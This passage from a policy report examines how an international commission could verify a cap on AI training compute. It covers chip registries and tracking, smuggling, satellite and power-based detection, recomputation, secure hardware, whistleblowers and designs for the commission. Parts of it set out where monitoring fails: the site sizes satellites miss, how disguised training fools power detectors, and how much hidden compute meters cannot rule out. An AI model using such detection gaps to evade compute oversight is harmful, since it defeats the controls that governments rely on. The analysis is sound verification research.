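The first declaration covers only existing chips. For new ones, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking them through the supply chain over relying on finding secret data centres later. One of their reasons is that distributed training lets many data centres work as one, so counting buildings is becoming less useful. Another is that very few firms can make the chips.

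Koopmanschap and Barten name five firms in the AI chip supply chain. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. An inspector at a packaging plant could register each accelerator as it came off the line. The commission would then follow it through testing and transport until another inspector confirmed its arrival at a monitored data centre.

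Inspectors could also check one firm's records against another's. Suppose each accelerator needs six stacks of memory, and the memory makers report selling 6.6 million stacks for it. That should be enough for about 1.1 million accelerators. If the packaging plant has registered only 1 million, inspectors can ask what happened to the other 600,000 stacks. UNSCOM used suppliers' records of growth medium in much the same way to uncover Iraq's biological programme.

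Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking technically sufficient for new chips, provided that governments also presume against any transfer outside the system and halt production at factories that inspectors cannot follow. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether, because there are so few plants. But their analysis deliberately leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty, and most steps need somebody's permission:

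| Step | Whose consent it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Declaration at entry | Every state that joins |
| Counting chips in a data centre | The state where the data centre stands |
| Inspecting chip and packaging plants | Mainly Taiwan, but also China for its own plants |
| Inspecting memory makers | South Korea, the United States and any other state with their factories |
| Tracking lithography machines | The Netherlands, and the states where the machines operate |
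| Following shipments | The exporting and importing states |
| Satellite images | Nobody's |
| Surveillance from aircraft | The state whose airspace they enter |
| Electricity records | The utility, and probably its government |

Taiwan has the most important factories in the chip supply chain, but it is not a member of the United Nations, and China, which claims the island, would probably resist any arrangement that treated it as a state. A commission would therefore need a special agreement to enter those factories.

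China also makes chips outside this chain. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, explain that the Chinese company SMIC produces fairly advanced chips on older lithography machines by printing several patterns on the same wafer. The method is expensive and causes more defects. But according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 interview with a supporter of tighter export controls, China imported roughly 90 of these older machines a year in 2024 and 2025. The interview suggests that if imports continue at that rate, China could approach or match the United States in making AI chips within a decade. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years, and both forecasts could be right. A registry meant to last into the late 2030s would still need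 inspectors in Chinese factories, which would require China's consent.

Even the rarest chipmaking machines are hard to track with certainty. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's extreme ultraviolet machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and Gilli and colleagues note that no evidence for the suspicion had become public by late July.

### The chips nobody has declared

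Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement. Governments therefore have to keep new chips from escaping the registry, find existing chips that nobody declared, and prevent the misuse of chips they know about. The eight proposals they compare concentrate on misuse. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that hidden existing chips are the problem most likely to defeat a strict agreement, because the other measures only work on chips that somebody has already found.

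In principle, inspectors have to find hidden stocks of chips only once. If every new chip enters the registry, nobody can add to them after the agreement begins, so the search matters most when states join.

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Chips' locations are harder to find than their owners, and Epoch AI identified the sites of only about 3 million chips, or 15%.

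That 15% understates what a commission could find, since Epoch AI worked from public sources and looked only for large sites. A commission could ask the known owners where their chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is very loose, because a million H100s would draw about 1,000 MW, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and a site of that size would be extremely difficult to hide.

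### What satellites and electricity records can show

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the best visible sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW. It can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers normally found on much bigger buildings, and satellites can detect this mismatch. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, nothing distinctive is visible from outside. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but these also show only the outside of the building.

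The 10 MW limit rests on very little evidence, from a single data centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four, with capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Even a method that finds half of such sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in published research.

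These limits also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think one cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They say this part of their analysis is very uncertain.

Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Data centres use power steadily day and night, which distinguishes them from most commercial buildings but not from cryptocurrency miners or some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, while between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW. If a test wrongly flagged 5% of innocent sites, inspectors would have about 50 false alarms to investigate among 1,000 candidates and about 1,000 among 20,000, more than the 731 inspections UNMOVIC made in Iraq before the 2003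 invasion.

Employees may be able to report data centres that satellites miss, although a small site has fewer employees who could do so. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would reward people who report illegal chip exports with 10–30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Allied commission in Germany paid its informers only 2.5%, though the two percentages are shares of different things. An engineer who exposed a secret government project would take a much greater risk than an employee who reported a trading company.

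### Hidden sites and the cap

Whether these limits matter depends on where governments set the cap. Like the earlier calculations, the table assumes that chips achieve 40% of their top speed.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Visible from outside if nobody hides it | Compute in 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 10²³ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to distinguish | 10²⁴ FLOP |
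| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 10²⁶ FLOP |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, and satellites would probably miss it. A site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to break a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. A state would need nearly 80,000 chips in operation, drawing about 80 MW, to break that cap within a year. Satellites could therefore provide much of the verification for the looser cap, but a commission checking the stricter one would depend almost entirely on a complete registry.

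The deterrence condition shows that satellites alone would be weak against a small site. If a government expected only a 10% chance of its site being found, other governments would have to threaten a penalty more than nine times the gain from cheating, and be certain to impose it. They would also need to find the site within weeks. Neither calculation allows for training spread over several small sites, which is another reason to count chips as well as buildings.

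### What smuggling reveals about tracking

No treaty has required anyone to track AI chips, but the United States has for years restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China. These controls test whether chips stay with the buyers a government has approved, though they are not a fair test of a treaty, because China never agreed to them.

On a visit to Taiwan in 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, according to Transformer. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which the chips went astray with "our customers' customers' customer", according to the Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges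 Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A registry that recorded only the first buyer would miss these later transfers.

Estimates of chip smuggling into China vary widely. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought in about 140,000 advanced chips in 2024. That would have been about 10% of the country's training capacity, though higher estimates reach 40%. Epoch AI has estimated that smuggled chips provide around a third of China's AI compute, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

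Courts have established much less. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that a Houston businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

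Nvidia calls the diversion insignificant. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson said the products diverted in recent court cases made up less than half of 1% of controlled products. Court cases include only smugglers who were caught, so the true share is probably higher. But even half of 1% of 20.2 million is about 100,000 chips. That number is small next to Nvidia's total sales, but if each chip matched an H100, together they could perform in a month a hundred times the compute that a 10²⁴ cap allows.

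The same report describes how Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 banned Nvidia chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, but could not tell where they were. Similarly, a commission might often have good evidence of a breach without knowing which site to inspect.

Chinese companies can use chips that never enter China. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about a million H100-equivalents of Chinese-designed chips and can use almost a million more over the internet, in Southeast Asian data centres. Inspectors could correctly register those chips in Malaysia or Thailand without learning who was using them. ChinaTalk also puts the American total at more than 30 million H100-equivalents. This is well above Epoch AI's count of all frontier chips in the world, probably because one newer chip can do the work of several H100s. A registry would therefore have to record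 computing power as well as the number of chips.

### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is the main American attempt to make chips easier to track. It would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspected any had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft would allow inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips.

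A trusted server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. In practice the limit is nearer 1,000 km, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre. A slow connection makes the chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. Servers in several places can narrow down the region without revealing the chip's exact address. The method depends on protecting the secret key each chip uses to sign its replies, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better security against tampering first.

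The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, concluded in September that location signals were also the cheapest option.

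Nvidia has since begun to require some tracking itself. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. However, TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told senators he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone.

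The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The Senate later included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that leaders of both parties in the House supported putting chip restrictions in the final bill. Congress had not passed the bill by 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

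China would have strong grounds to object to this tracking. Signals from chips in Chinese data centres would show an American company, and probably the American government, how much computing power China has and where it is. Beijing might also fear that chips that report their location could one day be shut down remotely. The Chip Security Act would not let anyone disable a chip, but Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting.

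A commission could answer the first objection by running the servers itself and reporting only which country each chip was in. The second would be harder to answer, because China would need proof that nobody had built a hidden switch into the chip. China also already discourages purchases of American chips to support its own industry. If it bought fewer of them, a commission would depend on China to declare the chips it made instead. The United States would have to accept tracking too, because most of the world's AI computing power is on its territory. But according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the Chip Security Act would require tracking only for exported chips.

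## Checking what declared chips are used for

A commission can count every chip in a data centre without knowing what the chips are doing. The same accelerators can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, and an inspector standing next to them couldn't tell which. The operator therefore has to declare what the chips are used for, and inspectors need a way to test the declaration without taking away the operator's models, data and code.

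### Snapshots and transcripts

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a scheme that researchers still build on. It relies on a model's weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. A large model has too many weights for one chip, so each chip holds some of them and updates them at every training step. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's built-in software would briefly pause the work and save a copy of those weights in the operator's storage. It would also compute a hash, a short code that is practically unique to that copy, and keep it where the operator can't alter it. If the operator later changed the copy, the hash would no longer match.

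The operator would also keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, its settings and the weights at intermediate points. Inspectors would pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to supply the transcript that explains it. Inspectors would then rerun parts of the transcript and check whether they got the same weights. A false transcript would have to produce the same millions or billions of numbers through a different computation, which Shavit thinks is probably very hard. Inspectors can work out from a genuine transcript how much compute the run took. The same run can give slightly different results each time, though, so they would have to accept near matches.

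Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the scheme would need. He assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. About 232,000 checks a year would then give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the scheme would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. But smaller runs leave traces on fewer chips, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors. Epoch AI now counts 20.2 million frontier chips, which would double both inspector counts if the chips were as fast as Shavit assumed. The 90% chance applies only to runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a snapshot from before a run crossed the limit doesn't show a violation.

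Shavit presented the scheme as a set of problems to solve. The software on the chip can't easily distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so he expected some chips would have to be exempt at first. Many chips already on the market also lacked the security features the scheme needed.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

Rerunning all the declared work would take as much compute as the work itself, so inspectors would rerun a random sample, following the same rule as for sealed containers of nuclear material. If a site with 10,000 H100s logged what each chip did each day, its log would have 600,000 entries after 60 days, one for each chip-day. At 40% of top speed, a run that breaks a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 29,000 chip-days, or roughly 5% of the log. One random check would have a 95% chance of missing the run, but 59 checks would have a 95% chance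 of finding it, because the chance that all of them miss is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would fill almost half the log, so five checks would be enough to give at least the same chance of finding it.

As with the containers, inspectors need more checks if each one is less reliable. Checking the log cannot reveal a run that the operator left out of it, so inspectors also need what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

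A single check can also involve many chips. In a large training run the chips constantly exchange results, so inspectors have to rerun the work of a whole group or obtain a record of what the other chips sent. Neither the American nor the Chinese government would send its companies' best models to a building the other controlled, so recomputation also requires a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

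### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 interviews with experts to propose six layers of verification, meant to back each other up. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters combined with recomputation. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

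Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat. They expect that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. The table lists the main methods for checking declared chips. It separates recomputation from power sensors, and adds resident inspectors and limits on links, which are not among the six layers.

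| Method | What it measures | Access it needs | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recomputation | Whether a rerun gives the declared result | Training records and a data centre both sides trust | Models, data and code | Needs trusted data centres |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips, or in and out of the site | Devices on the cables | Whatever passes through the cables | Designs |
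| Power sensors | Electricity the chips draw | Probes on the power supply | Some details of a model's design | Tests, mostly on single chips |
| Limits on links | How much data can leave a group of chips | Cables and network equipment | Few | Modest changes to existing equipment |
| Secure hardware | Which code a chip ran | Chips with suitable features | Few, if the chip is secure | Early versions on sale |
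| Resident inspectors | Equipment and activity at the site | Permanent entry | Whatever they see | Could start at once |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees know | Employees and a safe way to report | Whatever employees reveal | Could start soon |

Research has picked up since then. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, reported in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss recomputation, sensors and related methods.

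### Recording network traffic

A network tap copies the data that passes along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device for every link between a data centre and the outside world. A separate group of computers could later rerun the computations on the recorded inputs and check whether they produce the recorded outputs. The design must limit how much information the operator can hide in the traffic and prevent inspectors from extracting the operator's secrets from the device.

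The design doesn't address secret communication devices that bypass the tap, so inspectors would also have to search the building. Taps inside the data centre would reveal more because they would capture the numbers that chips exchange while computing. However, Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to need redesigned equipment next to the chips. Nobody has yet shown how to prove from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work.

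### Recognising training by its power use

Training and inference draw power in different patterns. When a model answers a question, data passes through it in one direction. In training, the chip also works backwards through the model to calculate how the weights should change, and then updates them. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so power use drops briefly, and a sensor can detect the drop.

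Three studies published in 2026 tested how well such signals reveal training, including training that the researchers had disguised as something else.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | Built into the chip | Probe on the power supply | Probe on the power supply |
| Hardware | Nine chip types, up to eight chips together | One H200 | One H200 |
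| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | Flagged at least 99.9% of training |
| Hardest disguises | 43–87% detected | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Not among those tested |

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from once-a-second readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They ran 162 different workloads and, over five rounds, devised ways to disguise training and then improved the detector. The detector wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that was not training. At that rate, if a site ran 1,000 non-training jobs and one hidden training job, inspectors would get about 31 false alarms along with the real one. They would need another method, such as recomputation, to identify the training job.

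The operator controls the software that reads the built-in sensors and could send inspectors false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the chip's power cables. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work, and their detector was 97% accurate on models it had not seen before. Disguising the work slowed training by 28–69%, so a cheater would need more chips or more time. But such probes might reveal secrets, because other researchers have reconstructed details of a model's design from a chip's physical signals.

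In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the permitted work on the chip and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching a detector what training looks like. Inspectors using this method don't have to predict how an operator might disguise training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

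One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate a site with 10,000 probes would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day. A commission looking for training runs that last weeks could probably ignore alarms that lasted only a few seconds. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an honest mistake. Like a discrepancy in a nuclear plant's accounts, it gives inspectors a reason to ask questions.

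The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If inspectors leave out a declared task, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which alert them to the omission. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and sometimes run known training jobs to test the monitor. They would also need recordings from several days, since in one trial a monitor based on a single day's recording flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

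Kimpson used one small model on one chip, while an advanced model trains on thousands of chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applied a related method to a whole data centre and detected training hidden among declared inference, but only in simulated power readings.

### What a power meter can't rule out

Inspectors who recognise training still don't know how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that a power meter alone places only a weak limit on that amount. Every operation takes energy, but how much depends on the number format, the values being processed and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose the declared work could take anywhere from 80 to 100 megawatt-hours. An operator who completes it with 80 can use the other 20 for hidden work, and the total will still look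 plausible.

On Nvidia's older A100 chips, the researchers calculated that in the worst case the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The worst case may not be achievable in practice, but they found a way to hide work equal to at least 41% of declared capacity.

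If inspectors can rerun the declared work and observe the chip's settings, the limit falls to 5.9% in the most restricted case. If the same percentage applied to a site with 10,000 H100s, an operator could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days, but would need more than six months to reach 10²⁵. Power measurement therefore works much better with recomputation, but the two together still leave a gap that matters under a strict cap.

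### Limiting the links between chips

Governments could also make large training runs difficult instead of recognising them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could still carry users' questions and the model's answers, because text takes up little space. Training across groups would be much slower, because the groups would have to keep exchanging updates to the whole model.

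For example, a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. A link of one gigabit per second would take about 27 minutes to send them, but could carry tens of thousands of pages of text every second. Inspectors need access to the cables and network equipment, but not to the code, so this method exposes few secrets. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably need only minor changes to existing technology.

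But better algorithms weaken the limit. If a training method needs only a hundredth of the usual traffic, as in the Google DeepMind work that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite, the exchange takes 16 seconds instead of 27 minutes. A group of 128 H100s could also exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months without using the outside links. A strict cap would require smaller groups, or inspectors would also have to watch what each group was doing.

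### Secure hardware

Baker and colleagues expect security features inside the chips to give inspectors the fullest view of what the chips do. In attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement identifying the software it is running. An inspector can then check remotely that the chip is running approved software that logs its work. Confidential computing also protects the data on the chip from the machine's owner. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already offer a form of it, which could let two governments test a model without either seeing the other's secrets.

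Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded government. According to Shavit, somebody with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, though usually only by damaging it in ways that later inspections could detect. Governments would also have to trust the manufacturer. Here too, China would probably worry about hidden switches in American chips, and the United States would worry about Chinese ones. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to check a finished chip against its published design.

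Engineers could instead attach a separate secure processor to an existing chip and enclose both in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it can communicate with. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Both governments would still have to agree on who built it.

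### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would therefore begin by giving inspectors continuous access to the chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work beside employees, question them about their work and examine the equipment. It claims this would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide.

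That is probably too optimistic about what inspectors can see. They can notice new cables, missing servers or an engineer who won't explain a project, but they can't observe a computation. They may be most useful for protecting other methods, by making sure that nobody moves a probe or bypasses a network tap. They would also see things unrelated to compliance, such as the site's layout and who works there, so a government might object to them more than to a sealed device.

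Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal what sensors miss, as when a Soviet scientist's defection exposed much of his country's biological weapons programme. Interviewers can look for contradictions between several employees' accounts. Baker and colleagues warn that the results depend on how well the employees lie, and that governments could abuse better lie detectors.

The chance that someone blows the whistle depends on how many people know the secret. If each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63% when 100 people know, but less than 10% when only ten do. A government can also make reports less likely by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. Whistleblowers would therefore need protection from their own government, perhaps including a new home abroad, and a confidential way to reach the commission. Baker and colleagues would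 accept only reports about breaches of the agreement and keep those reports private, which might make the programme more acceptable to governments with other secrets to protect.

### Auditing how companies divide their compute

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen published a proposal to limit capabilities research and verify the limit by applying compute accounting to a whole company. The company would log each job's chip-hours, chip type and user, and, depending on the job, its model, code and data. It would convert different chips into a common unit and use both AI and staff to separate capabilities research from other work. Experiments that helped with both capabilities and safety would count as capabilities research.

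In one of Dean and Larsen's examples of the published figures, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute, serving customers takes 19%, and 7% is idle. The company would also publish an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the outside auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. The auditor would need access to sensitive records but would still not see everything, because some customers use AI services on condition that the company keeps no record of their conversations.

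Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak, mainly because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They worry especially that a company could use chips outside its own accounts or label capabilities research as something else. A company could do either without anyone telling an outright lie. They estimate an error of about 6% with stronger measures, but that figure does not come from a trial.

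An error of 6% might be tolerable for a limit on the share of compute a company spends on an activity such as capabilities research. If the 6% is of the company's total compute, a company that reported spending 20% on capabilities research might really be spending 26%. But a 6% error would be far too large for a strict cap on single training runs. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 of them, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 hours.

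Dean and Larsen want companies to report the figures in a form that carries legal liability, such as financial disclosures. This would work best within one country, where a court can punish a company for misreporting. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with domestic rules on how companies divide their compute and moving to international ones if possible. An international commission could use the same logs, but it would have no court to punish a government that helped a company falsify them.

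### Switching chips off

Governments might agree on a limit before these methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the approaches they review still need years of research. In the meantime, governments could switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and check that they stay off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than identifying what a running chip is doing, because there is no permitted work that could hide a forbidden run.

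Inspectors would count the chips, disconnect the power and network cables, seal the racks, and install cameras and electricity meters. On later visits they would check the seals and a random sample of serial numbers. A hall with 10,000 H100s should draw almost no power when they are all off, so 1,000 chips running in secret would add an obvious 1 MW. A few dozen would be harder to notice on the building's meter, so inspectors would also want seals or a sensor on each rack.

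Idle chips are harder to check than disconnected ones because they still draw power and can start work immediately. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in about eight hours of idle time, and the idle signal varied from day to day. A disconnected chip should draw no current, so even a simple sensor could detect a change.

Verifying a shutdown also exposes very few secrets, because inspectors don't need to see any models, data or code. This largely avoids the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, although inspectors would still learn how many chips there are and where.

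Switching chips off is expensive. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million, and while they are off, nobody can use them to run a hospital's software or answer customers' questions. Scher and colleagues expect better controls on the chips to allow more use with fewer inspections. Governments could therefore switch chips back on as each method proved reliable, which would give chip owners a reason to help develop the methods.

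A government could also break the seals. If the cameras and seals sent signals continuously, inspectors would probably know within hours, but a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP almost as quickly. A cap of 10²⁷ would give other governments months to respond. Under a strict cap, inspectors could gain more time by removing essential parts from the servers and storing them elsewhere. The owner would then have to recover or replace those parts before starting a run.

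## Designs for a compute commission tested against the record

Checking a compute cap would require a body to employ inspectors, decide when they may enter a data centre and judge what they find. Researchers have proposed several such bodies, which differ mainly in how much power they leave with the United States and China and in what happens after a breach.

### Who would run it

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would put the two largest AI powers, the United States and China, in charge through an Executive Council. The council could later admit other states with influence over AI development, and a technical body would coordinate the checking. They want few governments on the council so that it can change the rules quickly. They still aim for worldwide membership in the agreement, because they expect a deal between the two powers alone to last only until the next country catches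 up, probably in a couple of years.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a multilateral organisation instead. The proposal came out of a research sprint on arms control data that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026. The organisation would deal with industry much as the OPCW does, but would rely first on a permanent monitoring network, like the test-ban commission. The network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when a member asked or the data showed an anomaly.

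The comparison with the test-ban network is weaker than it looks. A seismic station in Japan can record an explosion in North Korea without North Korea's permission, but a commission can get a utility's power records only if somebody hands them over. A state that hid a data centre would presumably also hide the records of its power use.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes a more modest agreement between the United States and China. Developers would have to declare in advance any training run above a threshold and let monitors follow it, but they could make the run as large as they liked. Each government would get a warning of what the other was building.

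| | Scher and colleagues | Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Daley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | United States and China, then as many states as possible | Many states | United States and China, with help from states that host chips |
| Who inspects | A technical body, alongside national intelligence agencies | The organisation's own staff | A secretariat that both governments run |
| What leads to an inspection | Inspectors stay at monitored sites, with challenge inspections elsewhere | Anomalies, requests and routine | Evidence of a breach |
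| Response to a breach | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project | Not specified | More inspection, or loss of market access |

In all three designs, the inspectors only report, and governments respond. The treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would also give its monitors the power to enforce it by pausing a project.

Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that governments can constrain the development and deployment of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. How much a commission could contribute depends on what a government would gain by racing alone. Suppose each government gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If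 racing alone brings 2, a government does better to hold back once it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, and a commission's reports of no violations might persuade it. If racing alone brings 4, racing is better whatever the rival does, and only a penalty can change that. Daley similarly warns that a leader who expects a lasting, decisive advantage has no incentive to join.

Governments could also start smaller. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, sets out five phases for an International AI Agency, from tests of advanced models to trial inspections of data centres. AI Frontiers suggests that the United States might first slow down at home in a crisis and then offer China a reciprocal audit. If China declined, the United States would have to give up its lead or abandon the slowdown.

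Governments will have to revise the rules of whichever body they choose often. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical convention's 1997 inspection procedures still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests leaving numerical thresholds out of the treaty text, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspection to agreements between each state and the IAEA. Negotiators could then update a number without asking every parliament to ratify the treaty again.

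### What earlier treaties provided for

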